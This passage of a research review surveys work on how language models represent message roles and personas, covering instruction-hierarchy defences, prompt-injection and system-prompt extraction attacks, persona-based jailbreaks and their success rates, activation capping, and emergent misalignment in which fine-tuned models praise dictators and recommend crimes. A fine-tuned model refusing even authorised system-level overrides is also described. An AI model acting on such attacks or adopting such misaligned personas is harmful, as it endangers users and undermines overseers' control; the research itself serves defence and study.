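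Suppose activations have two coordinates. A user tag adds 1 to the first coordinate and a tool tag subtracts 1, while text written in a user's style adds (3, 4). A probe trained on web passages, which lack this style, learns to use only the first coordinate. User-style text under a tool tag then scores 3 − 1 = 2, so the probe classifies it as user text, even though the tag and style directions are 53 degrees apart. A second probe with weights (4, −3) gives the style a score of 4×3 − 3×4 = 0, so its score depends only on the tag, at 4 for user and −4 for tool. A later layer of the model could identify the tag in the same way.

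The first probe would not learn this solution from its training data, because fitting web text does not require it to cancel out conversational style. A fairer test would train a probe on questions, replies, reasoning and web pages, each under every tag. If that probe could identify the tag, the models would have a separate tag signal that the original probes missed. If it failed, the case for one shared feature would be much stronger, at least for features that a linear probe can read.

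Evidence beyond the probe studies also suggests that tags have their own effect. In *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) found that in three of four open model families, a role marker has authority beyond that of its visible text. This added authority comes from a single learned vector, whose influence grows with instruction tuning. In Qwen3-8B, however, the text matters more.

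The direction that the role probes found seems to predict behaviour, though far from perfectly. Ye and colleagues report that role readings predict compliance with harmful requests. They also took 160 conflicts between system and user instructions from *Control Illusion* and used the ratio of Systemness to Userness to predict when the model would follow the user's instruction. The AUROC was 0.74, compared with 0.59 for a prediction from the number of tokens. The four models tested have 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the results may not hold for larger ones.

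### How training teaches shortcuts

Models may rely on style and position because these cues were enough to do well in training. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Illusion of Role Separation* by training models to separate roles and then checking what the models had learned.

Wang and colleagues began with a problem in the usual tests of the instruction hierarchy. These tests put the offending instruction in the user's message, as the training data does, so a model can pass by recognising suspicious wording. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data modelled on OpenAI's original hierarchy paper. They then gave it system messages with a restriction, such as telling a financial assistant not to recommend particular investments, and user messages that asked for exactly that. They also added a sentence lifting the restriction, either in the user's message, which has no authority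 to lift it, or in the system message, which does.

A model that tracks roles should refuse much more often when the sentence comes from the user than when it comes from the system. The original GPT-3.5 refused 100% of the time when it came from the user and 74% when it came from the system. For the fine-tuned model, the rates were 99.8% and 99.2%. Fine-tuning made the model more cautious but less sensitive to the source. The test used only 50 prompts and one model, but it shows that a high score for resisting users doesn't prove that a model distinguishes them from the system.

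In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues put the instruction in the system message and only data in the user message. The instruction might be to say whether a question calls for a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical answer. If the user then writes "What if humans could live forever?", the model should reply "Hypothetical" and not discuss immortality. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B on about 2,300 such examples and tested it on prompts in which the user tried to override a password check or extract the system message.

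Training raised the model's resistance to one set of extraction attempts from 4% to 33%. But when the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages, the replies stayed largely the same. The model had learned to obey certain kinds of task regardless of which message contained them. Adding swapped examples to the training data removed this shortcut and raised resistance to 96%.

The retrained model relied on position. In a simplified password test, it was right every time when the key instruction came first in the system message. When general sentences such as "You are an AI assistant" came before the instruction, its accuracy fell below 50%. Putting the same sentences after the instruction lowered its accuracy much less. To check that distance was responsible rather than the meaning of the added text, the researchers inserted empty tokens instead. In another version, they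 changed only the position IDs, the numbers that mark each token's place for the attention layers. In both cases, the model followed the system message less as the distance grew.

This agrees with the fall in Systemness that Ye and colleagues measured in a different model. But an instruction doesn't always benefit from coming early, as Laddha and colleagues found for conflicting lines in separate messages. Wang and colleagues' model had learned from data in which the system message always held the only real instruction, so position was an unusually reliable cue.

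Wang and colleagues suggest that the format encourages shortcuts, because only a few marker tokens distinguish system text from user text. Training the vectors of those markers hardly helped. Widening the gap between the position numbers of the two texts worked better. If the last system token had position k, the first user token received k + 1 + d, with d set to 256 or 512. With the original training data, this raised resistance to extraction from 33 to 62% in Llama and from 70 to 92% in Gemma-2-9b, with little loss of performance on ordinary inputs. Resistance to attempts to override the password check rose less, from 33 to 37% in Llama and from 37 to 50% in Gemma. Llama did slightly worse on one of the four tests.

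### Building roles into the model

A more direct approach is to add the role to every token's vector, so that the model need not infer it from markers. The segment embedding of Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, does this with four learned vectors, one each for system text, user text, outside data and the model's own output. The input vector for a token is then

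x = e(token) + s(role)

where e is the ordinary word vector and s is the role vector. In the pirate case, the word "English" in the system message and the same word in the user's message would start out with different vectors. For a model with 4,096 dimensions, this adds only 16,384 parameters. The role vectors learn their values during fine-tuning, along with the rest of the model.

Wu and colleagues measured how often models ignored instructions planted in data. In Llama-2-13B trained without examples of such attacks, role vectors raised the average from 50.6 to 66.4% on one set of tests. When the training included attacks, special markers alone achieved 99.2% on that set, leaving little room for improvement. On a harder set, role vectors raised the average from 82.9 to 90.3%. Wu and colleagues note that the method offers limited protection against attackers who adapt to it.

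*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) instead rotates the vectors of data tokens by 90 degrees. It splits each vector into pairs of numbers and replaces each pair (a, b) with (−b, a). The dot product of the old and new pairs is −ab + ba = 0, so every word's data vector is perpendicular to its instruction vector. The rotation doesn't change the vectors' lengths or the angles between data words, so it preserves the relations among words that the model has already learned. It adds no parameters, but the model still needs fine-tuning to learn what the rotation means.

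Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned six base models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on ordinary instructions, with no attacks in the training data. To measure separation, they placed an unrelated instruction either among the instructions or in the data. A model scores well if it carries out the instruction in the first case and ignores it in the second. Rotation raised the score by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points over a standard model given markers and a written explanation of which text was instructions and which was data.

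The gains in resistance to attack were uneven. Averaged over the six models, the success rate of instructions planted in data fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark and from 45% to 36% on another. When the attack came directly from a user, the success rate fell by about 9 points on two benchmarks and 3 on a third. It didn't change on the fourth, though the rate for Llama-3.1-8B rose from 66.0% to 78.4%.

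The role vectors of Wu and colleagues did not consistently improve results in this comparison. Wu and colleagues had reported a gain of almost 16 points for Llama-2-13B on one version of the test, but here the difference from the standard model was about 1 point. The benefit may therefore depend on details of the training.

### Whether internal separation improves obedience

Zverev and colleagues also trained linear probes to distinguish instruction tokens from data tokens in Llama-3.1-8B, using prompts designed to rule out clues from individual words. With rotation, the probes were 100% accurate from the first layer, as expected, because the rotation builds the distinction into the input. They also stayed the most accurate in later layers. With role vectors, the probes also started at 100%, but in later layers accuracy fell to about the level of the standard model. That could explain why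 role vectors improved obedience less, though a comparison of three designs can't establish it.

A probe could reliably separate the two kinds of token in the standard model, but only after several layers. This is some evidence that role boundaries don't vanish inside ordinary models. It isn't decisive, because a base model with no instruction tuning also reached reliable separation, and the probe may have relied on the surrounding context instead of the markers. Either way, having a distinction that a probe could read did not make the standard model obey it.

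A second measurement relates more closely to how the model might use a token. The researchers found a direction at layer 15 that separates instructions from other text, and counted how many data tokens had a positive score along it, meaning they resembled instructions. In the standard model, 12% of data tokens scored positive, as did 39% of the tokens in planted instructions. Rotation reduced these figures to 5% and 15%, and the model also followed planted instructions less often.

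To test for a causal link, Zverev and colleagues took the model trained with rotation and gave the planted instruction its ordinary, unrotated vectors, leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. Across 1,000 examples, the model followed the planted instruction almost twice as often. The role information in the input therefore affects how often the model follows planted instructions. The test doesn't establish that the layer-15 direction causes the increase, because changing the input changes everything computed from it.

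If role information fades with depth, supplying it again at each layer should help. *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2025) adds a separate learned role vector at every layer. For Llama-3.1-8B with three levels of privilege, this adds about 400,000 parameters, or 0.005% of the model. Automatically optimised attacks succeeded 1.6 to 9.2 times less often than against methods that mark roles only at the input. This fits the idea of a fading signal, but the extra parameters could also help in some other way. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Learning* (2025) keeps the input vectors of Wu and colleagues and adds a second learned vector for each role.

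None of these designs guarantees separation. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) presents a proof that models can't block every planted instruction if they represent trusted and untrusted text in the same way. The proof partly relies on untrusted text entering the same attention computation as the instructions, which rotated data tokens still do.

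Most of this work also concerns a simpler problem than the pirate case, where both lines are instructions and differ only in rank. The rotation distinguishes instructions from data, and Kariyappa and Suh gave system and user instructions the same privilege level. Of the designs tested here, only the role vectors of Wu and colleagues mark the English rule and the French request differently, and their experiments covered only single-exchange conversations.

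## Personas as positions in a low-dimensional space

The line "You are a pirate captain" should affect every sentence of the model's reply. Researchers studying how models represent such characters therefore usually record activations while the model is answering, instead of at the last token of the prompt.

*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes a method that Chen and colleagues developed in 2025. Chen's group instructed Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to show a trait, such as sycophancy, and then to suppress it. The difference between the average activations in the two conditions is called a persona vector, though it represents a single trait rather than a whole character. The group found vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination, and in further analyses for optimism, impoliteness, apathy and humour. Adding the evil vector while a model ran made its answers malicious,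 and subtracting it suppressed such answers. But the vectors shifted together when the group fine-tuned the models, so they were not independent, and seven traits are too few to show how whole characters relate to each other.

### A map of 275 characters

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, extended the method to whole characters in three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). They used Claude Sonnet 4 to help create a list of 275 characters, from editors and gamers to ghosts and hives, and five system prompts for each. The models answered the same 240 questions under each prompt, such as "How do you view people who take credit for others' work?", producing 1,200 replies per character. The researchers collected another 1,200 from the default Assistant, using four neutral system prompts and one condition with no system prompt.

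Another model graded how well each reply played its character. A reply counted as fully in character if it didn't mention being an AI, and as partly in character if the model still identified as an AI but showed some of the character's attributes. The researchers discarded the other replies and averaged the residual stream at the middle layer over all response tokens. Every character answered the same questions, so the topics largely cancelled out between characters. Characters with at least ten replies of each kind received two vectors, so the 275 characters produced between 377 and 463 vectors, depending on the model.

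Lu and colleagues then ran PCA on these vectors. Explaining 70% of the variance took 4 components for Gemma, 8 for Qwen and 19 for Llama, which is few compared with the thousands of dimensions in the models' activations. When they repeated the analysis with 240 traits instead of characters, it took only 4 to 7 components.

The first component ran from bohemians, bards and ghosts to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. Each character's position along it was similar across models, with correlations above 0.92 between every pair. The later components differed more between models. The second ran from collective beings such as swarms to individuals such as teenagers in Qwen and Llama (correlation 0.89), but from informal to systematic characters in Gemma. On the third, the correlation was only 0.56 even between Qwen and Llama.

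The default Assistant lay only 3% of the characters' range from one end of the first component, but at least 27% from either end of each of the next nine. In Qwen, pirates were among the five characters least similar to the default Assistant.

The first component partly depends on which characters the researchers chose, since PCA finds whatever varies most among them. *The Granularity Axis* (2026) applies a similar method to 75 social roles graded from micro to macro, and tests whether the first component follows that scale instead. Some of the first component may also reflect how completely the model took on a character, rather than which character it was, because the model still called itself an AI when it only partly played a character.

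### What the map leaves out

The low dimensionality applies to averages over hundreds of replies. Lu and colleagues tested persona space on ordinary use, with 18,777 Assistant replies from a public collection of chats. Its components explained 19.4 to 33.6% of the variance in the activations for these replies.

Persona space captures between a fifth and a third of the variation in ordinary chats, which is well above chance. Qwen's 463 vectors could span at most 463 of its 5,120 dimensions, and a random subspace of that size would capture about 9% of the variance on average. Most of the variation still lies outside persona space, and Lu and colleagues suggest that it reflects the content and syntax of the replies.

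So a few coordinates can summarise how characters differ, but not what the model computes as it writes a particular sentence. The pirate's choice between English and French could depend largely on activity outside this space. The figure is consistent with separate language and conflict signals, but it doesn't show that they are separate, because a signal can lie partly inside a subspace and partly outside it.

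Some of the variation within this space may come from things other than persona. For example, a request for a poem might push activations towards the bard persona even when the model remains the Assistant. The variance along a direction is also a poor guide to its effect on behaviour, which can be large even when the variance is small.

### The Assistant Axis

Since the first component seemed to measure similarity to the Assistant, Lu and colleagues defined a direction that measures it explicitly. At each layer, the Assistant Axis is

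a = μ_default − μ_characters

where μ_default is the average activation for the default Assistant and μ_characters is the average of the vectors for fully played characters. It is a mean difference, like those used for instruction conflicts.

The first component, by contrast, comes from the characters alone, without any information about the Assistant. The two directions had a cosine above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model and above 0.60 at every layer. This is far above chance, but directions with a cosine of 0.71 are still about 45 degrees apart. In another model, Llama 3.1 70B, the default Assistant didn't lie at either end of the first component, so Lu and colleagues recommend the mean difference for other models.

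By definition, the default Assistant scores higher than the average character on the Assistant Axis. Its extreme position on the first component is more informative, because the method did not guarantee it.

To test whether the axis affects behaviour, the researchers added it to the activations at a middle layer, at every token. They had the models play 50 characters close to the Assistant, such as lawyers and debuggers, and asked questions such as "Who are you?" The models normally still call themselves AI systems when playing these characters, but steering away from the Assistant made them more likely to stop doing so. Asked where it came from while playing an economist, Qwen normally answered that Alibaba had developed it, but after steering it said it was born in São Paulo. Gemma more often took on non-human identities, while Llama took on human and non-human ones equally often. Stronger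 steering made Llama and Gemma write mystical, theatrical prose.

Steering towards the Assistant along this axis also made models much less likely to give harmful replies to persona-based jailbreaks, which ask a model to play someone willing to help with harmful requests. Without steering, these jailbreaks produced harmful replies 65.3 to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5 to 4.5% for the same kind of request without a jailbreak. The steered models usually still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer, and refusals rose only slightly.

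These tests measured identity and harm. They leave open whether steering the pirate towards the Assistant would also change the language of its reply.

### Traces in models before chat training

A base model has learned to predict text but has not yet had the training that turns it into an assistant. Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis on the base version of Gemma, using replies that the chat version had written. The first three components matched those of the chat model, with cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83. This shows that the base model already distinguishes such characters when it reads them. The analysis didn't test whether the base model would play them in the same way, because the chat model had written all the text.

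The researchers also steered two base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, along axes taken from their chat versions, and had them complete openings such as "My job is to". When steered towards the Assistant, the models more often named supportive and professional occupations, such as therapist and consultant, and less often gave religious purposes. They also more often described themselves as friendly or helpful. Lu and colleagues conclude that the Assistant derives mostly from helpful human characters in the original training text and acquires other associations, such as being an AI, later.

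### Movement during a conversation

A model's position on the axis can change without any instruction to play a character. Lu and colleagues had other language models act as users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The replies stayed near the Assistant end when the subject was coding, and mostly stayed there when it was writing. They moved well away from it when users discussed emotional problems or pressed the model about its own nature. This happened in all three models, whichever model played the user.

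Lu and colleagues call this persona drift, but a reply's position on the axis seems to depend more on the latest user message than on the position of the previous reply. They turned each user message into a vector summarising its meaning and used it to predict where the next reply would fall. The messages explained 53 to 77% of the variance in the replies' positions, but only 10% of the variance in the change from one reply to the next. In one conversation, a run of ordinary how-to questions brought Qwen back to the Assistant range after it had been playing a criminal.

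This result could also mean that the axis partly reflects subject matter. The researchers balanced the topics when they built the axis by using a fixed list of questions, but they have no such control when they compare a conversation about grief with one about code.

Position on the axis partly predicted harmful answers. The researchers generated 2,750 opening replies in various characters, then followed each with 440 harmful questions. The opening reply's distance from the Assistant correlated with the rate of harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52, explaining 15 to 27% of the variation. Replies near the Assistant end rarely led to harmful answers. Among replies farther from it, the rate also depended on the character. Angels and demons were about equally distant from the Assistant, but demons gave more harmful answers.

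Personas may be less stable in longer coding sessions. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models on coding work that included a session of 1,242 turns. Drift was common but varied greatly between models, with average scores from −0.15 to 0.83 on a scale of 0 to 3. A judge scored the models' replies, so the results don't show whether the activations moved along the Assistant Axis.

Beckmann and Butlin studied how a persona persists between replies, using a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had come to describe itself as conscious. Attention stores vectors for every earlier token, and the researchers shifted those for the model's own past replies towards the Assistant, leaving the text unchanged. When asked ten times who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time without the edit and a "language model" every time with it. On 12 further questions, the edit lowered its average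 score from 5.5 to 2.1, where 0 was fully Assistant and 9 was fully the conscious character. The experiment used only one conversation, but it suggests that the pirate's voice in a later turn depends partly on stored activations from its earlier replies, and not just on the system message.

### Activation capping

Constant steering towards the Assistant can damage a model's other abilities. Lu and colleagues therefore developed activation capping, which changes an activation only when it falls too low on the axis:

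h' = h − v · min(v·h − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest permitted score. Suppose τ is 10. If an activation scores 4, the minimum is −6, so the formula adds 6v to the activation and raises its score to 10. If it scores 12, the minimum is 0 and the activation stays the same.

The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of scores in the replies they used to build the map. The average Assistant reply was also near that value, so the cap probably alters many ordinary activations as well as extreme ones. They applied the cap at every token, in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

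Capping reduced harmful replies to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Anthropic's *assistant axis*, a summary of the research, gives the reduction as roughly 50%. If harmful replies start at 65 to 89%, a 60% reduction leaves 26 to 35%. The researchers chose the layers and threshold by trying many settings on these same jailbreaks and tests, so the effect might be smaller on new ones. In replayed conversations with simulated users in distress, capped models suggested contact with other people where the uncapped models had encouraged isolation.

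The unchanged instruction-following score is weak evidence that a model's persona can be controlled separately from how well it follows instructions. But the benchmark didn't test conflicts between system and user instructions. A cap that kept the pirate closer to the Assistant might still affect which language rule it followed.

*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) gives more direct evidence that persona and language are not cleanly separate. Using 30 characters and 50 questions, the study extracted the axis from Qwen3-32B in 31 languages. The cosine with the English axis averaged 0.743 and ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. Noise can't explain most of the gap, since two separate estimates of the axis in the same language had a cosine of 0.969 for English and 0.886 for Swahili. Languages with a larger share of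 web pages tended to have axes closer to the English one, though Chinese was an exception at 0.621.

The default Assistant also scored below the English threshold in all 30 other languages. A cap set at the English threshold would therefore alter its normal replies in each of them, most of all in the languages with the least text online. The direction that separates a pirate persona from the Assistant may also depend on the language. No human checked the machine-translated prompts, so the translations could account for some of the difference between languages.

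The practical effect was smaller than one might expect from the angles. Yoo and colleagues steered the model away from the Assistant on persona-based jailbreaks in nine languages. Steering along each language's own axis raised the rate of harmful assistance by only 2.1 percentage points more than steering along the English axis.

### The case for a curved map

The Assistant Axis and persona vectors both treat personas as points that straight lines can connect. If this is right, a point halfway between a pirate and a librarian should be a sensible mixture of the two. But if personas lie on a curved surface, the halfway point may fall off the surface, where there are no personas, just as a straight line between two cities passes underground.

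Xu, Xu and Wu (2026), in *PersonaManifold*, tested this with about 2,000 personas in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. About 1,500 personas were descriptions of ordinary people and 500 were literary characters. The models answered 40 questions about concrete situations as each persona. The researchers recorded the activation at the last token of each reply, subtracted the corresponding activation for a reply with no persona, and averaged the results.

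Xu and colleagues estimated that the personas occupied a surface with 15 to 23 dimensions. This is not directly comparable with the 4 to 19 components that Lu and colleagues found. PCA counts the straight directions needed to cover a given share of the variance, while Xu and colleagues estimated the number of independent directions of movement along the surface at a given point. A circle, for example, has one dimension by their measure, but PCA needs two components to describe it. In Xu and colleagues' data, PCA needed 200 to 500 components to retain 99% of the variance.

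To measure distance along the surface, the researchers connected each persona to its nearest neighbours. They counted a step as shorter if it went in a direction in which nearby personas often varied, and longer if they rarely varied in that direction. The distance between two personas was the length of the shortest path between them through the network.

They then tested whether these distances matched behaviour. Each test used a triplet of personas: an anchor, one whose answers to a separate set of questions resembled the anchor's, and one whose answers differed. A measure was right if it placed the similar persona closer to the anchor, so guessing would score 50%. The table shows the percentage of triplets each measure got right.

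| Distance measure | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line (Euclidean) | 62.1 | 61.5 | 60.8 |
| Straight line, rescaled for variance | 64.3 | 63.9 | 63.0 |
| Path through neighbours, not rescaled | 65.8 | 65.1 | 64.3 |
| Path through neighbours, rescaled | 68.2 | 67.0 | 65.9 |

The gain of 6.1 points in Llama is real but modest, and curvature doesn't account for all of it. Rescaling alone added 2.2 points, and it also works in a flat space because it changes the units along each direction, much as the covariance correction does for a probe. Following a path without rescaling added 3.7 points, but that could partly reflect clusters and gaps between personas, which can lengthen a path on a flat surface too. Xu and colleagues found that their curvature estimates barely correlated with how densely the personas were packed, but they didn't run this check on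 the triplet scores.

The gain in accuracy was largest for persona pairs whose paths curved most. In Llama, accuracy rose from 58.9% to 70.6% for the most curved quarter of pairs, but by only 1.4 points for the straightest quarter. This supports the idea that the map is somewhat curved, especially among fictional characters, for whom the gain was also above average.

All the distance measures made many errors, though. Even the best one got almost a third of the triplets wrong in Llama. The triplets were fairly easy, because the dissimilar persona's behaviour was at least three times as far from the anchor's as the similar one's. Unreliable labels are unlikely to be the main reason for the errors, as human judges who read ten answers from each persona agreed with the labels 86.1% of the time. Averaging each persona into a single point may have discarded some of the relevant information.

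Steering provides further evidence for curvature. Xu and colleagues moved the models from one persona to another in small steps, either in a straight line or along the surface, and compared the dialogues. For pairs with strongly bent paths, Llama's replies at each step were more consistent along the surface than along the straight line, scoring 0.72 compared with 0.58 on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. Across all the pairs they judged, people also rated the dialogues along the surface as more natural, at 3.82 out of 5 compared with 3.41. When the path was nearly straight, the two methods did about equally well.

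The Assistant Axis is a straight line, but it can still summarise the main trend across a curved map of personas. The curvature suggests, however, that the axis is less reliable over long distances or for mixing characters. The mystical prose that appeared under strong steering might mean that activations had left the region of ordinary personas, though large additions to the activations can disrupt a model for other reasons.

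### How misalignment training moves the persona

Fine-tuning can change a model's persona in all later conversations, whereas a prompt changes it for only one. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts how Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code in 2025. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in answers unrelated to code. This effect, called emergent misalignment, appeared in 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to a wider set. It largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course.

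A change of persona could explain why such narrow training has broad effects. Beckmann and Butlin note that a common form of fine-tuning can train a model to add a constant vector b to its residual stream. If b = αv, where v is an existing persona direction, fine-tuning has the same effect as steering along v in every conversation. The model wouldn't need to learn malicious answers on each new topic, because it could already produce them when playing a malicious character.

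*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found changes that fit this account. Its method breaks activations into many features, each responding to a recognisable kind of text. Misalignment training strengthened features for role-play, sarcasm and manipulation, and weakened those for refusal, empathetic language and the Assistant's identity. The same kinds of feature changed in every model tested. Most features didn't change at all, and a small fraction accounted for most of the total shift.

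Nadaf tested whether the persona directions exist before the harmful training and whether the training depends on them. In Qwen2.5-14B, he compared activations for identical replies after two system prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other describing the same speaker as careful. Because the replies were identical, any difference came from the described speaker. He found a four-dimensional subspace for each of four domains, including code and sports. The average overlap between these subspaces was 0.513, where 1 means identical, compared with less than 0.001 for random subspaces.

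He then fine-tuned the model while removing this subspace from its activations. Broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size made no difference. Adding the subspace's direction to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. These results are strong evidence that activity in the subspace can cause misalignment in this model.

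Removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, which seriously complicates the result. The removal may have prevented broad misalignment by blocking that learning altogether, rather than by stopping the narrow behaviour from generalising. The contrast between reckless and careful speakers is also narrower than the 275-character map, so the subspace need not line up with the Assistant Axis.

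The movement also depends on how the model is fine-tuned. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) measured shifts in Qwen2.5 along a misalignment direction taken from models misaligned by low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights. When the researchers trained all the weights instead, the chat models moved slightly in the opposite direction, with an average cosine of −0.073 after insecure code and −0.065 after secure code. The near-identical figures suggest this shift came from the training method rather than the harmful content. A direction found with low-rank fine-tuning may therefore fail to reveal misalignment in a fully fine-tuned model.

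## How a persona changes the encoding of truth, preferences and traits

Suppose the pirate captain believes in krakens. If a user asks about them, the model will probably reply in character that krakens are real. Beckmann and Butlin set out two views of what the persona changes. On the first, it only filters how the model expresses judgements that don't depend on the persona, so the model's activations might still mark the claim as false. On the second, the judgements themselves are relative to the persona, so adopting it might also change how the activations mark the claim.

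One way to compare the views is to train a truth probe on the default Assistant and test it on another persona, such as a pirate. If the model's judgements of truth depend on the persona, then when it plays the pirate it might represent different claims as true along the Assistant's truth direction, or use a different direction.

| What the pirate persona changes | Assistant's truth probe on "krakens exist" | Truth probe retrained on the pirate |
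|---|---|---|
| Only what the model says | Still scores it as false | Points the same way |
| Which claims the model marks as true | Scores it as true | Points the same way, if trained on claims that pirate and Assistant agree about |
| How the model encodes truth | Becomes unreliable on all claims | Points a different way |

A persona could have several of these effects at once, and the result could differ between truth, preferences and traits.

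### One preference direction for several personas

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for a direction that tracks how much a model prefers a task. They gave Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B two tasks at a time, such as a maths problem and a short story, and had the model choose one to complete. From many such choices among 6,000 tasks, they estimated a utility for each task. The standard model for this assumes that a task's appeal varies from one choice to the next around an average μ, with a spread σ. The probability of choosing task i over task j is then

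P(i over j) = Φ((μ_i − μ_j) / √(σ_i² + σ_j²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Tasks with equal utilities give a probability of 0.5. Fitting finds the utilities that make the observed choices most likely.

The researchers then trained a linear probe to predict the utilities from the activation at the token that ends the user's message. On new tasks, its predictions correlated with the measured utilities at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. The probe also outperformed one trained on a separate text-embedding model, which represents what a task is about but makes no choices.

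Gilg and colleagues next gave Gemma six persona prompts: a mathematician, a strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, an AI called Aura that claims to have experiences, and an evil character who enjoys suffering. The evil persona's utilities had a correlation of −0.146 with the Assistant's. If the Assistant's probe tracked the Assistant's preferences regardless of persona, its predictions for the evil persona should also have had a slightly negative correlation with that persona's utilities, but the correlation was +0.243. Gilg and colleagues also trained a probe on each persona and tested it on every other. In all 42 combinations, the probe predicted the new persona's utilities better than the training persona's own utilities did.

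These results are evidence against a pure filter, but the personas share only part of their preference encoding. A correlation of 0.243 explains about 6% of the variance in the evil persona's utilities. In the 30 combinations that did not involve the Assistant, the probes' predictions correlated at 0.43 with the active persona's preferences, but at 0.67 with those of the persona the probe was trained on. The probes may have partly learned to recognise content that the training persona liked, such as equations.

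Gilg and colleagues found that the probes for different personas had an average cosine similarity of only 0.09. The personas may still use the same directions, because several perpendicular probes predicted the preferences of a single persona.

### When the reading reverses

In a stricter test, Gilg and colleagues kept the task fixed and changed the persona. They placed prewritten replies in the model's turn, each fulfilling either one of 500 harmful requests or a harmless rewrite of it. In Gemma, the preference probe scored harmful replies 4.52 points below harmless ones under the Assistant persona, but 1.15 points above them under the evil persona. On the same conversations, the text-embedding probe scored harmful replies lower under both personas, by 3.23 and 1.01 points, so wording alone is unlikely to explain the reversal.

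The gap reversed only at the end of Gemma's reply. In Qwen, and at the end of the user's message in Gemma, it shrank towards zero.

The probe also responded to much smaller changes. The researchers wrote ten-sentence biographies and changed only the sentence about an interest, making the character either fascinated or bored by, for example, TED talks on AI. Among 50 tasks, the probe ranked the one matching the edited sentence first in 36 of 40 comparisons in Gemma and 26 of 28 in Qwen.

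The direction also controlled choices in Gemma. Steering added the vector to one task's tokens and subtracted it from the other's. The Assistant's chance of choosing the first task rose from about 1% at the strongest negative setting to 99% at the strongest positive one. For the six other personas, the average range was 5% to 95%. Steering could make the evil persona choose a harmless task, so the vector does more than increase obedience to the persona prompt. The same method had no comparable effect in Qwen.

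Probes gave mixed results on personas created by fine-tuning. When Gilg and colleagues trained Qwen to be a sadist, the Assistant's probe predicted the sadist's preferences with a correlation of −0.10, and the sadist's probe predicted the Assistant's at +0.05. Each probe predicted its own persona's preferences well, at 0.94 for the Assistant and 0.71 for the sadist. But in Llama-3.1-8B, the Assistant's probe predicted the utilities of all eleven fine-tuned characters better than the Assistant's own utilities did. For a misaligned character, the correlation was 0.25 with the probe and −0.14 with the Assistant's utilities. The researchers picked the best layer for each Llama character, which favours the probe. They suggest that larger models may keep the preferences of different personas more separate, though the two experiments also differed in the kind of training.

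### Traits and refusal

How a model encodes traits also seems to depend on the persona. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* (2026), a workshop paper, extracted vectors for traits such as assertiveness under several prompted personas, instead of only under the default Assistant. The vector for the same trait changed materially with the persona, and the changes were consistent across traits and personas. They also corresponded to differences in how well the vectors steered the model and how well probes detected the traits.

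Some of this may come from differences in how characters express a trait. An assertive pirate bellows orders, while an assertive librarian calmly repeats the rule about food. The mean difference between the pirate's assertive and unassertive replies will include the bellowing as well as the assertiveness, even if the two characters share a more abstract direction for the trait. Either way, the problem is the same for someone who wants to use the Assistant's vector on a pirate.

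The evidence on refusal fits a filter somewhat better. Zhong (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, concludes that earlier layers compute the refusal, and the late layers, which shape the model's output, then control whether the model refuses. Treating refusal as one isolated direction would still miss its dependence on persona.

### A model playing Darwin

Truth is harder to study because a researcher needs to know what the character believes. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) therefore used historical characters. Charles Darwin, for example, would have accepted that light travels through a luminiferous aether but rejected the claim that the Sun orbits the Earth. Both claims are false, so their truth can't explain any difference in how the persona affects their scores. The researchers wrote 120 claims of each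 kind for each of 15 characters, ten of them real people and five typical figures of an era.

They trained truth probes on 800 true and 800 false statements. In their main tests, they placed each claim in a user's message and read the probe at the claim's last token. They rescaled the scores so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1.

The simplest ways of creating a persona were a system prompt and a set of up to 32 biographical questions and answers. The researchers also fine-tuned models on 300 in-character answers and used Open Character Training, a longer procedure based on a written description of the character's outlook. For comparison, they trained models to be broadly misaligned.

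Alongside the probes, the researchers ran two behavioural tests. In the first, they put a false claim in the model's own turn, challenged it by saying that many experts disagreed, and checked whether the model stood by the claim. In the second, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. The table gives the results for Llama-3.3-70B.

| Training | Rise in truth score | Stood by the claim (%) | Reasoned from the claim (%) |
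|---|---|---|---|
| In-character answers | 0.05 | 14.2 | 34.5 |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62.3 | 70.1 |
| Misalignment training | 0.28 | 56 | 82 |

The misalignment row isn't strictly comparable with the others. Its claims included denials of historical atrocities, and the truth score covers only the historical claims, which moved most.

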